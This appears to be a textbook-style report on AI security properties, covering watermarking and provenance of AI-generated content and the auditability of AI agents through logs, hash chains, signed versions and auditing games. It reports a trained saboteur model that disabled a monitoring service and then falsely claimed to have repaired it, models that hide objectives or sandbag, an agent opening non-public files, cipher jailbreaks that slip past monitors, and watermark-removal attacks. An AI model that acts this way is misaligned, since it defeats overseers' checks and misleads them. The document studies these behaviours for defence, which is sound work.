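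The best-supported argument for a separate name is that it draws attention. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for Meta's Llama 2 language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with the security of AI. Word counts are a rough measure, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom discuss the models' weaknesses to attackers systematically. If a topic as large as security can get so little attention when it is grouped with safety, a smaller one such as auditability could easily be overlooked when it is grouped with integrity.

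### "Security-critical" but optional

At first sight, the proposal contradicts itself. If auditability is critical to security, a team should not be free to leave it out.

The contradiction goes away if only the name is optional. Every team would then have to protect what auditability describes, but could give it a separate heading or cover it under the triad. The proposal's wording fits this reading fairly well, since practitioners use the properties to "underscore" something already there. The reading also suits detectability, for which Qi and colleagues offer data integrity as an alternative heading.

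It works less well for auditability, because they do not say which part of the triad would cover it. A team that did not use the term "auditability" would have no obvious part of the triad under which to list the work. The separate-failure test helps to show whether integrity could cover auditability, by checking whether auditability can fail while the whole triad holds.

| Imagined case | Integrity means unaltered data | Integrity includes system integrity |
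|---|---|---|
| Auditability: a customer rents cloud servers and hides an illegal service in an innocent-looking model | Separate failure | Separate failure, unless the provider's system is supposed to detect such services |
| Auditability: a chatbot user writes forbidden requests in cipher, and the provider's monitors miss them | Separate failure | Failure of integrity |
| Detectability: a user removes the watermark from a generated picture and sends it to a newspaper as a photograph | Separate failure | Failure of integrity if the developer intended its pictures to stay recognisable |

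The cipher case is the easiest to classify. The provider built its system to refuse certain requests and report them, and somebody manipulated it into doing neither. Qi and colleagues' broad definition of integrity already covers this, so making auditability a separate property would add no protection here.

The cloud case is different because the customer owns the model. The model does what the customer intended, nobody has tampered with it, its secrets are safe and it runs on time. The cloud provider and the police want to examine it, and the owner is hiding something. The triad usually describes a system from its owner's side, so it barely covers cases where other people need protection from the owner. This part of what Qi and colleagues call auditability has the best claim to being a separate property.

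In the watermark case, whether the triad is violated depends on whose system the tester considers. For the picture generator, the triad may hold completely, since the user was entitled to the picture and altered only their own copy. The newspaper, however, has accepted a false photograph as genuine, so its data lack integrity if integrity includes authenticity, as it does in American law. Both results are correct, which explains how Qi and colleagues can put detectability under data integrity and still treat it as distinctive. The developer could review its own system against the triad, find no problem and never consider the newspaper.

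Qi and colleagues recommend watermarking AI-generated content because many people who share it make no effort to disguise it. They concede that strict detectability is exceedingly hard to achieve. For any watermarked text, there is in theory another text with the same meaning and no watermark, and an attacker with enough information could find it. A reader might object that detectability therefore cannot be a security property, because a security property has to hold when someone tries to break it.

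This objection would also rule out confidentiality, which fails against a sufficiently powerful attacker but is still accepted as a security property. A team can say that its watermark should survive cropping by a casual user without claiming that it will survive an expert with access to the detector. However, if the team cannot name any attacker that its watermark would withstand, it should describe the watermark as a safety measure, which may still be useful, rather than as security.

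The more serious weakness is that the proposal gives no rule for when to adopt either property, a problem it shares with the note on additional properties in ISO/IEC 27000. The imagined firm whose agent pays suppliers could decide that it needs auditability because money is at stake, or that it does not because the agent handles only routine invoices, and the proposal gives no grounds for rejecting either decision. Without such a rule, a company under pressure to release a product can postpone any property labelled optional. A later section sets out conditions for deciding.

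### Making the additions mandatory

Qi and colleagues use the 2014 American guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices to argue for naming security separately from safety. The same example also provides some of the strongest evidence for compulsory additions. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to consider cybersecurity, which suggests that naming and recommending something may not be enough.

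The incentives are similar for detectability. The developer of a picture generator pays for the watermark, but the benefits go mostly to newspapers, voters and people whom fraudsters impersonate. If watermarking is optional, developers will tend to do less of it than those people would want. Optional audits have a similar problem in the cloud case, because a customer who is hiding an illegal service is very unlikely to choose to be audited.

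Legal liability may not make up for this. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that an American company that built no guardrails could be liable if its model caused harm. A company that followed best practice might escape liability if users got past its guardrails. Developers can also argue that there is no settled best practice for resisting such attacks. Describing auditability as optional does not weaken that argument, whereas requiring it would give a court a standard to compare the company's conduct with.

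Compulsory additions have to be limited to the systems that need them. Otherwise, the bank would have to watermark its credit scores. The draft AI Act set such a limit by requiring record-keeping only for high-risk systems. A rule limited this way looks much like an optional property with a condition attached, except that a legislator sets the condition and a regulator can enforce it.

Legislators can also demand more than engineers can deliver. Bezombes and colleagues warn that some techniques for securing AI were not mature enough to standardise fully in 2023. On detectability, Qi and colleagues describe policymakers who write laws that suit ordinary use and then expect those laws to settle hard questions about attackers. A law can require developers to mark their output, but it can't ensure that every mark survives a determined attacker. If legislators assumed it could, people might come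 to trust any picture without a mark.

### Dropping the additions

The opposite view is that a team should keep the triad, define integrity broadly and drop the extra names. Much of the argument for this also comes from Qi and colleagues, whose definition of system integrity covers adversarial examples, jailbreaks, prompt injection and the unauthorised use of connected apps. The definition covers more as the system does more, so a model that manages a user's messages lacks integrity if an attacker can make it delete them. A definition this broad can usually also cover a missing log or a lost watermark.

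On this view, auditing and watermarking are controls rather than security properties. A log, for example, helps the owner find out that someone has manipulated the system. No longer listing such controls as properties would also avoid the duplicates in earlier lists. Bezombes and colleagues come close to this position when they suggest treating data poisoning as a form of data manipulation, which existing standards already address to some extent, and writing guidance to make the connection clear.

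This argument is persuasive for the cipher case and fairly persuasive for watermarks. It is weakest where the system's owner is the adversary, because the owner also decides what the system is intended to do. In practice, the wide definition also covers a missing log only if somebody has already specified that the system should keep one. A team whose specification omits logs can find that its system performs its intended function and record that integrity holds.

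## 2023 to 2026: detecting AI-generated content

However a team classifies detectability, it needs to know how reliably anyone can identify AI-generated pictures and text. By late 2026, several large developers were marking their models' output, partly because European law required it. Many of those marks never reached the people who needed them, and a determined forger could avoid them.

### Three approaches

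A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer places in the words or pixels, usually while the model is generating them. Someone with the right detector can find it later. The signal survives copying and pasting because it is part of the content.

A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file, stating which tool made or edited it. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets standards for showing where online content came from, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). The tool signs the record with a private key, just as the customer signed a share order in an earlier section. Anyone can check who issued the record and whether somebody has changed it.

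The third approach works on unmarked content. A company trains a classifier on examples of human and AI writing to detect differences in style, such as frequently used phrases.

| Approach | What the model's owner has to do | Who can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Change how the model generates content, guard any secret key and provide a detector | Whoever has access to the detector | Weak on short or predictable text |
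| Provenance record | Sign a record and attach it to each file | Anyone with software that reads the format | Easily separated from the file |
| Detector for unmarked content | Nothing | Anyone who has the detector | Error rates vary and are hard to predict |

The third approach needs no help from the owner. But Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that these detectors perform poorly on text unlike their training data. They may also wrongly flag more work by some groups, such as non-native speakers. As models write more like people, developers have to keep retraining the detectors.

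A developer could instead store everything its model writes and search the archive for matches, but keeping every user's conversations would greatly weaken confidentiality.

### A text watermark step by step

The method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed is simple enough to work through by hand. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark adds a rule to this process:

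1. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list containing the rest.
3. It adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws its next token as usual, and the software makes new lists for the step after.

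An earlier version of the rule banned red tokens outright. This caused trouble with predictable text, because "Obama" should nearly always follow "Barack" but may be red. Giving green tokens a bonus instead has a strong effect only where several tokens are likely. A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But if "Obama" is red and had a 99.9% chance before the bonus, it still has a chance of over 99%.

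The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the lists for each token in the text and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who does not know the rule should use green tokens at about the rate γ. If g of the T tokens are green, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens above what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Chance alone would give an average of 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Under the test's assumptions, an unmarked text would score at least this high about 11 times in a million.

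Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on 200-token passages from a small open model, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. On average, about 160 of the tokens were green. With the threshold set at a z of 4, which allows about 30 false alarms per million, the detector caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text.

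### What the false-alarm rate assumes

The figure of 11 in a million is calculated as if the green tokens were independent coin tosses. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 40 times in an article will produce 40 green tokens without using a model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

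The figure also uses the normal distribution as an approximation. An exact calculation for the same example gives about 13 in a million, so the error is small. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports simulations that show almost no departure from the normal distribution when the vocabulary is large compared with the length of the text.

Detection is much less reliable for short texts. If a text has only 60 tokens and 39 are green, the share is still 65%, but z falls to 2.3, and about one in 100 unmarked texts would score at least that high. A single social media post is often too short for a confident answer.

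Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many mistakes at scale. A forum that checked 100 million human-written posts against the threshold in the example would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them. If only 1,000 other posts carried the watermark, most of the flagged posts would be by people. A teacher who checks 30 long essays would expect far fewer false alarms, but 11 in a million is still the chance that an unmarked text gets a high score, not the chance that a student with a high score is innocent.

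Zhang, Edelman and colleagues observe in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that a developer can calculate a limit on how often a watermark detector raises false alarms only because the watermarking scheme adds its own randomness. The developer of a style-based detector can test it on samples of human writing, but those tests don't guarantee a similar false-alarm rate for other writers.

The calculation also assumes that the writer does not know the rule. Someone who knows it could write text that appears to come from the model, perhaps to discredit a genuine document. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the rule secret and running the detector on its own servers, but outsiders then have to ask the developer to check each text.

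### SynthID-Text and its live test

Google DeepMind published its own scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024. It replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. In a three-round version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. A secret key and the last few tokens determine whether each token scores 0 or 1 in each round. The software pairs the candidates at random, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair and breaks ties at random. The model writes the token that remains after three rounds.

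The detector recalculates the scores for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be higher if the tournament chose the words. Dathathri and colleagues usually used 30 rounds in their experiments. They proved that, with two candidates in each match, every token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random scores. The green-list bonus lacks this property because it makes some tokens more likely than the probabilities the model assigned.

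Google then tested the scheme on users of its Gemini chatbot. It sent a random share of queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without, and collected about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference.

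The live test is good evidence that users did not mind the watermark, although it counted only those who chose to rate an answer. It did not measure how often a detector could find the watermark after people edited the answers and pasted them elsewhere. Google later used the scheme in Gemini, and Dathathri and colleagues believe this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark.

Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models in August 2026. By December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words.

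According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), factual passages and computer code carry less of a watermark because often only one word or symbol is correct. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next word. Text watermarks could therefore become harder to detect as models improve, unless developers compensate.

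People also worry about AI watermarks on their own writing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format a release could end up with an AI signature on it. Anthropic explains that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses. A few corrected commas may therefore leave too little to detect, but a translation is more likely to be marked because Claude chooses every word. If a researcher wrote a paper in Portuguese and had Claude translate it, the translation would be marked even though the ideas were hers.

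### Limits of signed records

A signed record can give a more definite answer than a watermark, because checking a signature doesn't involve estimating probabilities. But a user can remove the record before posting the file. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform could deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious. That would be fair only if every honest photographer had equipment that signs pictures and every website preserved the signatures.

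The provenance records that do arrive may also be unreliable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) concluded that C2PA's specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals. They describe their study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, and they advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

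*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that credentials and watermarks are evidence of how someone produced a file, but the event it depicts and the caption beside it need separate confirmation. For example, a genuine photograph of a 2019 flood could have accurate credentials and still mislead people if someone posted it as today's news.

Some developers use both provenance records and watermarks. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to its images, adds a SynthID watermark and offers a service for checking them. Using both is sensible because the watermark may remain after a website discards the record, and the record can hold details that a watermark leaves out, such as the name of the tool.

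### How many generators mark their output

In 2025, most image generators did not mark their pictures in a way that software could read. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used systems. They made at least two images with each, read the documentation and any public code, and ran the available detectors. They found machine-readable marks in 19 systems (38%), some of which marked only part of their output.

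| Type of system | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Developers offering their own model | 8 of 10 |
| Apps built on another company's model, through its online interface | 6 of 15 |
| Open models hosted on the website Hugging Face | 2 of 10 |
| Apps that use other developers' models under their own brand | 3 of 15 |

Marking was therefore common among developers that ran their own models and rare elsewhere. Some developers' marks did not carry over to the apps that other companies built on their models. Twelve of the 19 systems used metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the picture and is easy to remove. Only eight used an invisible watermark. The survey could have missed a watermark if the developer neither disclosed it nor released a detector.

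These figures predate the legal duty to mark content, and practice has since changed. *AI Watermarking* identified only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. That count was probably too low, since the survey had already found an invisible watermark in a product from Stability AI. A year later, files from OpenAI and the video company Runway also carried SynthID watermarks.

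### What happens to the marks on social media

A mark helps most people only if the platform where they see the content reads the mark and shows a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 September 2026 in *Drowning in AI Slop*, which had not yet been peer reviewed. They used ten popular tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, 15 of which carried a machine-readable signal. They posted the files on four platforms and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

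The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, where few people will look. Earlier in 2026, a test by the publication Indicator found that Instagram labelled 14% of uploads. Instagram may have improved considerably since then, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different generators.

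The researchers also downloaded the posts where they could, to see which signals remained. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could still detect. Google's tool checks for the SynthID watermark. This small test supports the expectation that watermarks survive a platform's routine processing better than attached records do. It also means that a labelled video may have no readable record of its origin once someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

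The results were worse for the content that matters most. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, along with some on AI itself, and examined 500 by hand. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified had a platform label, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers judged the posts by eye, and their definition covered realistic fakes made with any software, so some of these files may never have carried a mark, and a platform that relies on marks would miss them.

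Platforms can also mislabel human work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found nine platforms that said they detect AI content through embedded signals, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when human work is mislabeled.

### Checking a developer's claim without the key

A regulator or customer may want to confirm that a model watermarks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do this for Claude without Anthropic's key, using a published test. The tester asks the model to write a sentence containing a particular number and then choose one of four fruits. In a scheme like SynthID-Text, the words just before a choice influence it, so if a watermark is present, a given number should push the model towards the same fruit however the sentence began.

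The test detected a watermark that Desyatirikov had added to a small open model. It found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says carries one, in any of ten configurations.

This does not show that Anthropic's claim is false. SynthID-Text can skip the watermark when the same few tokens have already appeared, to avoid repetitive writing. If a developer's software also treats tokens in the user's prompt as having appeared, and the tester's prompt contains the number, the watermark switches off at the point the tester is examining. Desyatirikov produced this effect in the open model but does not claim that Claude works the same way.

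A redesigned test made the model assemble the number itself. On Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number's last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some numbers much more often than others. That broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the official result was inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also varied by 59 points on a similar test. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them varied as much as Fable had, with no refusals, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

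Outsiders who want a reliable answer therefore need access to the developer's detector. In December 2026, Anthropic's was available only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. A company that buys a model partly for its watermark should ask for access before signing, then test the detector on text whose origin it knows.

### Why no watermark resists every attacker

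Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of watermark for detecting AI-generated content when people may try to hide its origin. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without making the content noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits.

"Watermarks in the Sand" (2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether one answer to a prompt is as good as another. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from one good answer to many others. The result holds even if the attacker does not know the secret key or which scheme the developer used.

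Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary writing. The attacker does not have to preserve the original's meaning. For example, a student who wants to cheat needs only an essay that would earn the same grade. Judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one, and the tools for judging improve along with the models. The assumptions fail when a prompt has a single correct answer, but then the developer cannot vary the wording to hide a watermark.

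In experiments on a 2023 model, Zhang and colleagues reduced the average z-score for the green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual detection threshold, with little change in text quality as rated by another model. They had similar success against two other text watermarks.

The proof does not contradict Kirchenbauer and colleagues' claims for their method. They calculated that, under the strict rule that bans red tokens, a 1,000-token text would still have a z of about 6.3 after an attacker changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way. This result covers a limited number of changes, as a weak watermark's guarantee does.

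A forger may be able to avoid watermarking by using a model without a watermark, and even an unbreakable watermark in Gemini would not identify that model's text. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on developers agreeing to watermark their output, and that this is hard to enforce on open models that people run on their own computers.

### What a team can claim

A weak watermark can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues suggest using one to keep AI-generated text out of training data, to make cheating and misinformation harder, and to trace exact copies of a text. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* favours using watermarks to study the wider flow of AI content rather than to establish the origin of a single file with certainty. For example, a platform could estimate what share of its new posts came from watermarked models, provided it allowed for the watermarks it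 failed to detect.

The table below sets out what different results would justify.

| Result | What a team may claim | What it should not claim |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds a watermark in a long text | Our model probably wrote or edited some of this | The person who submitted it did none of the work |
| The detector finds nothing | We found no sign of our model | A person wrote this |
| A file has a valid signed record | The record names this tool, and its signature is valid | The picture shows a real event |
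| Tests on unedited output go well | Our detector finds a stated share of texts of this length, at a stated false-alarm rate | Our output is always detectable |
| Tests with stated edits go well | The watermark usually survives these edits | Nobody can remove the watermark |

A developer might say that its detector finds 95% of watermarked English passages of at least 400 tokens after light editing, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. A newspaper could use those figures to decide how much weight to give a result, which it couldn't do with a claim that the developer's text is "fully watermarked".

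A team should claim only that marking may make a determined forger spend some extra effort or time. A high detection rate on untouched files does not support a stronger claim, because nobody in that test was trying to avoid detection.

### Whose security detectability protects

Detectability usually protects a system that belongs to someone other than the developer, such as the newspaper that accepted a false photograph. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* gives examples of false images affecting decisions. A fake payment record may lead to a transfer of funds, and a fake portrait may give someone access to another person's account. In both cases, the image generator works normally and its owner loses nothing.

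If an insurer accepts customers' photographs of damaged cars, a generated picture of a dented door would damage the integrity of its claims process. Checking each photograph for watermarks and signed records would catch customers who used a popular generator and did not edit the picture. The insurer should still inspect cars when a claim is large or unusual. If it stopped these inspections because the detector found no mark, it would be easier to defraud than before. Readers can make the same mistake, and Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cite studies in which labels on some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading content without a label.

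Marking AI-generated content lets developers keep their own models' output out of future training data. But customers often want content with no sign that a machine made it, so a developer that marks everything may lose business to one that does not.

A watermark does little to identify the person responsible. Anthropic says that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, which protects honest customers' privacy. If an insurer finds Claude's watermark on a forged repair bill, it learns that Claude was probably involved, but it would need other records to find out who asked for the bill.

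## 2024 to 2026: auditability and accountability

Records of who used an AI system, and for what, are especially important for AI agents, because agents can pay suppliers, change software and visit other organisations' websites with nobody watching. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice.

### Records, auditability and accountability

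Records, auditability and accountability are easily confused. A record is a stored account of what the system did. A system has auditability if an examiner can find out what it actually did, even if someone tries to hide part of it. It has accountability if each action can be traced to someone who answers for it.

Suppose an AI agent that pays a firm's suppliers sends £9,000 to a fraudster. If the log records only the time and the amount, the firm can't tell what went wrong. If it also records every document the agent read, an examiner can find the line in a false invoice that redirected the payment. But if three managers share the login that set the agent's limits, the firm may still be unable to tell who is accountable for the loss.

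Accountability can also exist without auditability. A finance director may have agreed in writing to answer for every payment, but without a detailed log the director cannot learn whether a fraudster, a software fault or a colleague caused a particular payment. A log is a control that supports both properties, but it does not guarantee either of them.

### Why an adversary makes this a security matter

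Poor records go from being a management problem to a security problem when an attacker hides something by editing the log or disguising a request, as with the ciphers that Qi and colleagues describe.

An agent can also damage the tools that people use to examine it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) experimented with models they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. In one test, such a model was asked to repair a crashed service that monitored other models' outputs. The model removed the patterns the service searched for, leaving the service unable to detect anything, and then reported that it had fixed the service.

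A log containing only the agent's report would have recorded a successful repair. An examiner needs software that the agent cannot change to record the actual edits.

The worst-case reasoning used for other security properties applies here too. A log that misses 1% of actions at random is probably good enough for the firm's accountants, but an attacker who knows which actions the log misses will use only those.

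### Linking each action to a person and an instruction

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, propose that a person should define an agent's scope and objectives before it starts. The surrounding software would then keep a journal of its activity automatically, and people could attribute each decision to a human or to the AI. Their framework is conceptual, and tools to support it were still in development. For the payment agent, it could work like this:

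1. A named manager writes the instruction, such as "pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 per invoice". The software stores it under a reference number.
2. The agent receives its own login and does not borrow an employee's.
3. Whenever the agent uses a tool, the software records the time, the login, the model version, the reference number, what the agent asked the tool to do and what happened.
4. An examiner starts from a disputed payment and follows the reference number back to the manager.

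The instruction that authorised a payment may differ from the text that caused it, so the journal has to include what the agent read. If the journal left out the false invoice, an examiner would trace the £9,000 payment to a manager who had not authorised it.

The journal also has to make each action traceable to an accountable person. An entry that attributes a payment to "agent 7" identifies only the software, so the firm needs to decide beforehand who is responsible for agent 7.

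### Hash chains

An intruder or a dishonest employee may change the log after the event. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry carries a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and from the previous entry's fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is a hash function. Changing one entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it.

You can calculate a toy version by hand. The fingerprint starts at zero. For each payment, the new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the amount paid and dividing by 997. Suppose a clerk later changes the second payment in the log from £900 to £90.

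| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400 | 400 | £400 | 400 |
| 2 | £900 | 339 | £90 | 526 |
| 3 | £250 | 789 | £250 | 604 |

An examiner who recalculates the chain gets 526 for the second entry, where the log has 339. A careful clerk would replace the later fingerprints too, and the altered log would then look consistent. The firm can catch this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone the clerk doesn't control, such as its accountants. If they hold 789 and the log now ends in 604, someone has changed the log.

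The toy formula is far too weak for real use. The clerk could change £900 to £1,897 without changing any fingerprint, because the amounts differ by 997. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

Even with a strong hash chain, the clerk can rewrite or delete anything added since the firm last sent out a fingerprint. The chain also preserves false entries along with true ones, and it cannot reveal an action the software never recorded. It protects the data integrity of the log, which is only part of what an examiner needs.

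### Signed model versions

An examiner also has to know which model acted. A developer can hash the weights, the system prompt, the list of tools and the main settings, and sign the hash with a private key. The software that loads the model checks the signature and writes the version into every log entry.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent in the Australian case was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. An investigator who tested only the public product would therefore have tested a different system.

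A signature identifies a model but does not show that it is safe, since a developer can unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor. Having the right version also does not guarantee that an examiner can reproduce what happened. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, notes that an agent can take very different actions from identical starting points because the model's output is partly random. Rerunning the model therefore shows only what the agent might have done, so an examiner needs a record made at the time to establish what it did.

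Signed versions also help people judge whether an audit is out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If an audit report names a signed version, a customer can at least check whether they are using the model the auditor examined.

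### How much an auditor may see

What an auditor can learn depends on what the developer lets them see. The levels below often overlap in practice.

| Access | What an auditor can examine | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Answers to ordinary users | Internal versions, and the reasons for the answers |
| Extra control over queries, such as choosing the first words of the model's answer | Behaviour that seldom appears in ordinary conversation | Behaviour that no query happens to trigger |
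| Weights and internal calculations | Signs of behaviour that the model does not reveal in words | Meaning that nobody can yet interpret |
| Training data | Where a behaviour may have come from | Data the developer did not hand over |
| Logs, company records and staff interviews | What the company did and knew | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned |

Most outside assessments use only public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers share more, they usually do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees. They can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, so even an auditor with excellent access may be unable to publish an unwelcome finding.

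Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit relies on the company's own claims. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. The next level, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information and covers the whole organisation. Only at the fourth level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

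Auditability therefore depends on the threat model. An honest developer that wants to catch a dishonest customer can give its auditors everything they ask for. If the developer is the suspected adversary, no current audit can rule out that it has deceived the auditors.

### Four ways to measure auditability and accountability

A team that claims to have these properties should be able to support the claim with numbers.

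| Measure | How to calculate it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | Actions traced to one identified party, divided by all actions | Proposal with no standard method |
| Reconstruction share | Incidents that an examiner can correctly explain from the records, divided by all incidents examined | Proposal with no standard method |
| Time to discovery | Time from an incident until someone responsible recognises it | Established in ordinary security work |
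| Planted-fault success | Share of deliberately planted faults that an auditor finds, together with the number of false alarms | Established in research, but not as a standard for products |

The total number of actions used to calculate the attribution share should come from a source other than the log. Suppose the payment agent's log contains 970 payments, and 940 of them can each be traced to one authorised person. Using the log's own total gives a share of 96.9%. If the bank statement lists 1,000 payments, the true share is 94%, and the firm should first investigate the 30 payments missing from the log.

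To measure the reconstruction share, a firm can stage incidents and give the records to an examiner who doesn't know what happened. If the examiner correctly explains 17 of 20, the share is 85%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. Using only real incidents would also be misleading, because it would leave out those nobody has discovered.

The average time to discovery also leaves out incidents that nobody discovers. A company that never looks for incidents may find only the obvious ones and report a short average. The average is more informative alongside the success rate on planted faults, which accounts for the faults that the auditor missed.

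### Blind auditing experiments

Researchers measure planted-fault success with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues established this format in 2025 with *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted.

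Human teams cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for large trials. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from Anthropic, therefore gave the same game to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for broader tests, with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

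In other games, auditors had to sort suspicious models from harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, included models that concealed their abilities during tests. Treutlein and colleagues used a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit to look for their saboteur models.

| Game | Auditor | Task | Result |
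|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Find one model's hidden objective | Three teams found it |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | AI agents | The same puzzle | 13% of single attempts succeeded, and 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Taylor and colleagues | A team of three or four people, with 160 hours of work and then 80 more | Sort five models | 1 of 5 correct, then 2 of 5 |
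| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, in two hours | Sort five models | 5 of 5 correct |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent, 16 attempts for each model and set of tools | Name the planted behaviour in up to ten guesses | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |

The contrast between the two sorting games is the most useful result for security. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to hide, and a researcher identified all three without wrongly flagging either harmless model. Taylor and colleagues faced a group trying to fool them and did worse than the 2.5 correct answers that coin tosses would give on average. Auditability has to hold when someone is hiding something, so the second game is the better test of it. Some hidden behaviour can escape testing, even by skilled people with plenty of time.

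Neither game gives a reliable success rate. Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, and Taylor and colleagues say that one team and so few models cannot support statistical guarantees. Their opponents also built the concealment in directly, as a malicious developer might, and concealment that arose by accident could be easier or harder to find.

The automated part of Anthropic's audit was much weaker than the combined result suggests. The AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations but on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the agent summarised them and averaged their scores. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. A company that monitors only averages could miss a serious incident even when it holds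 proof of one.

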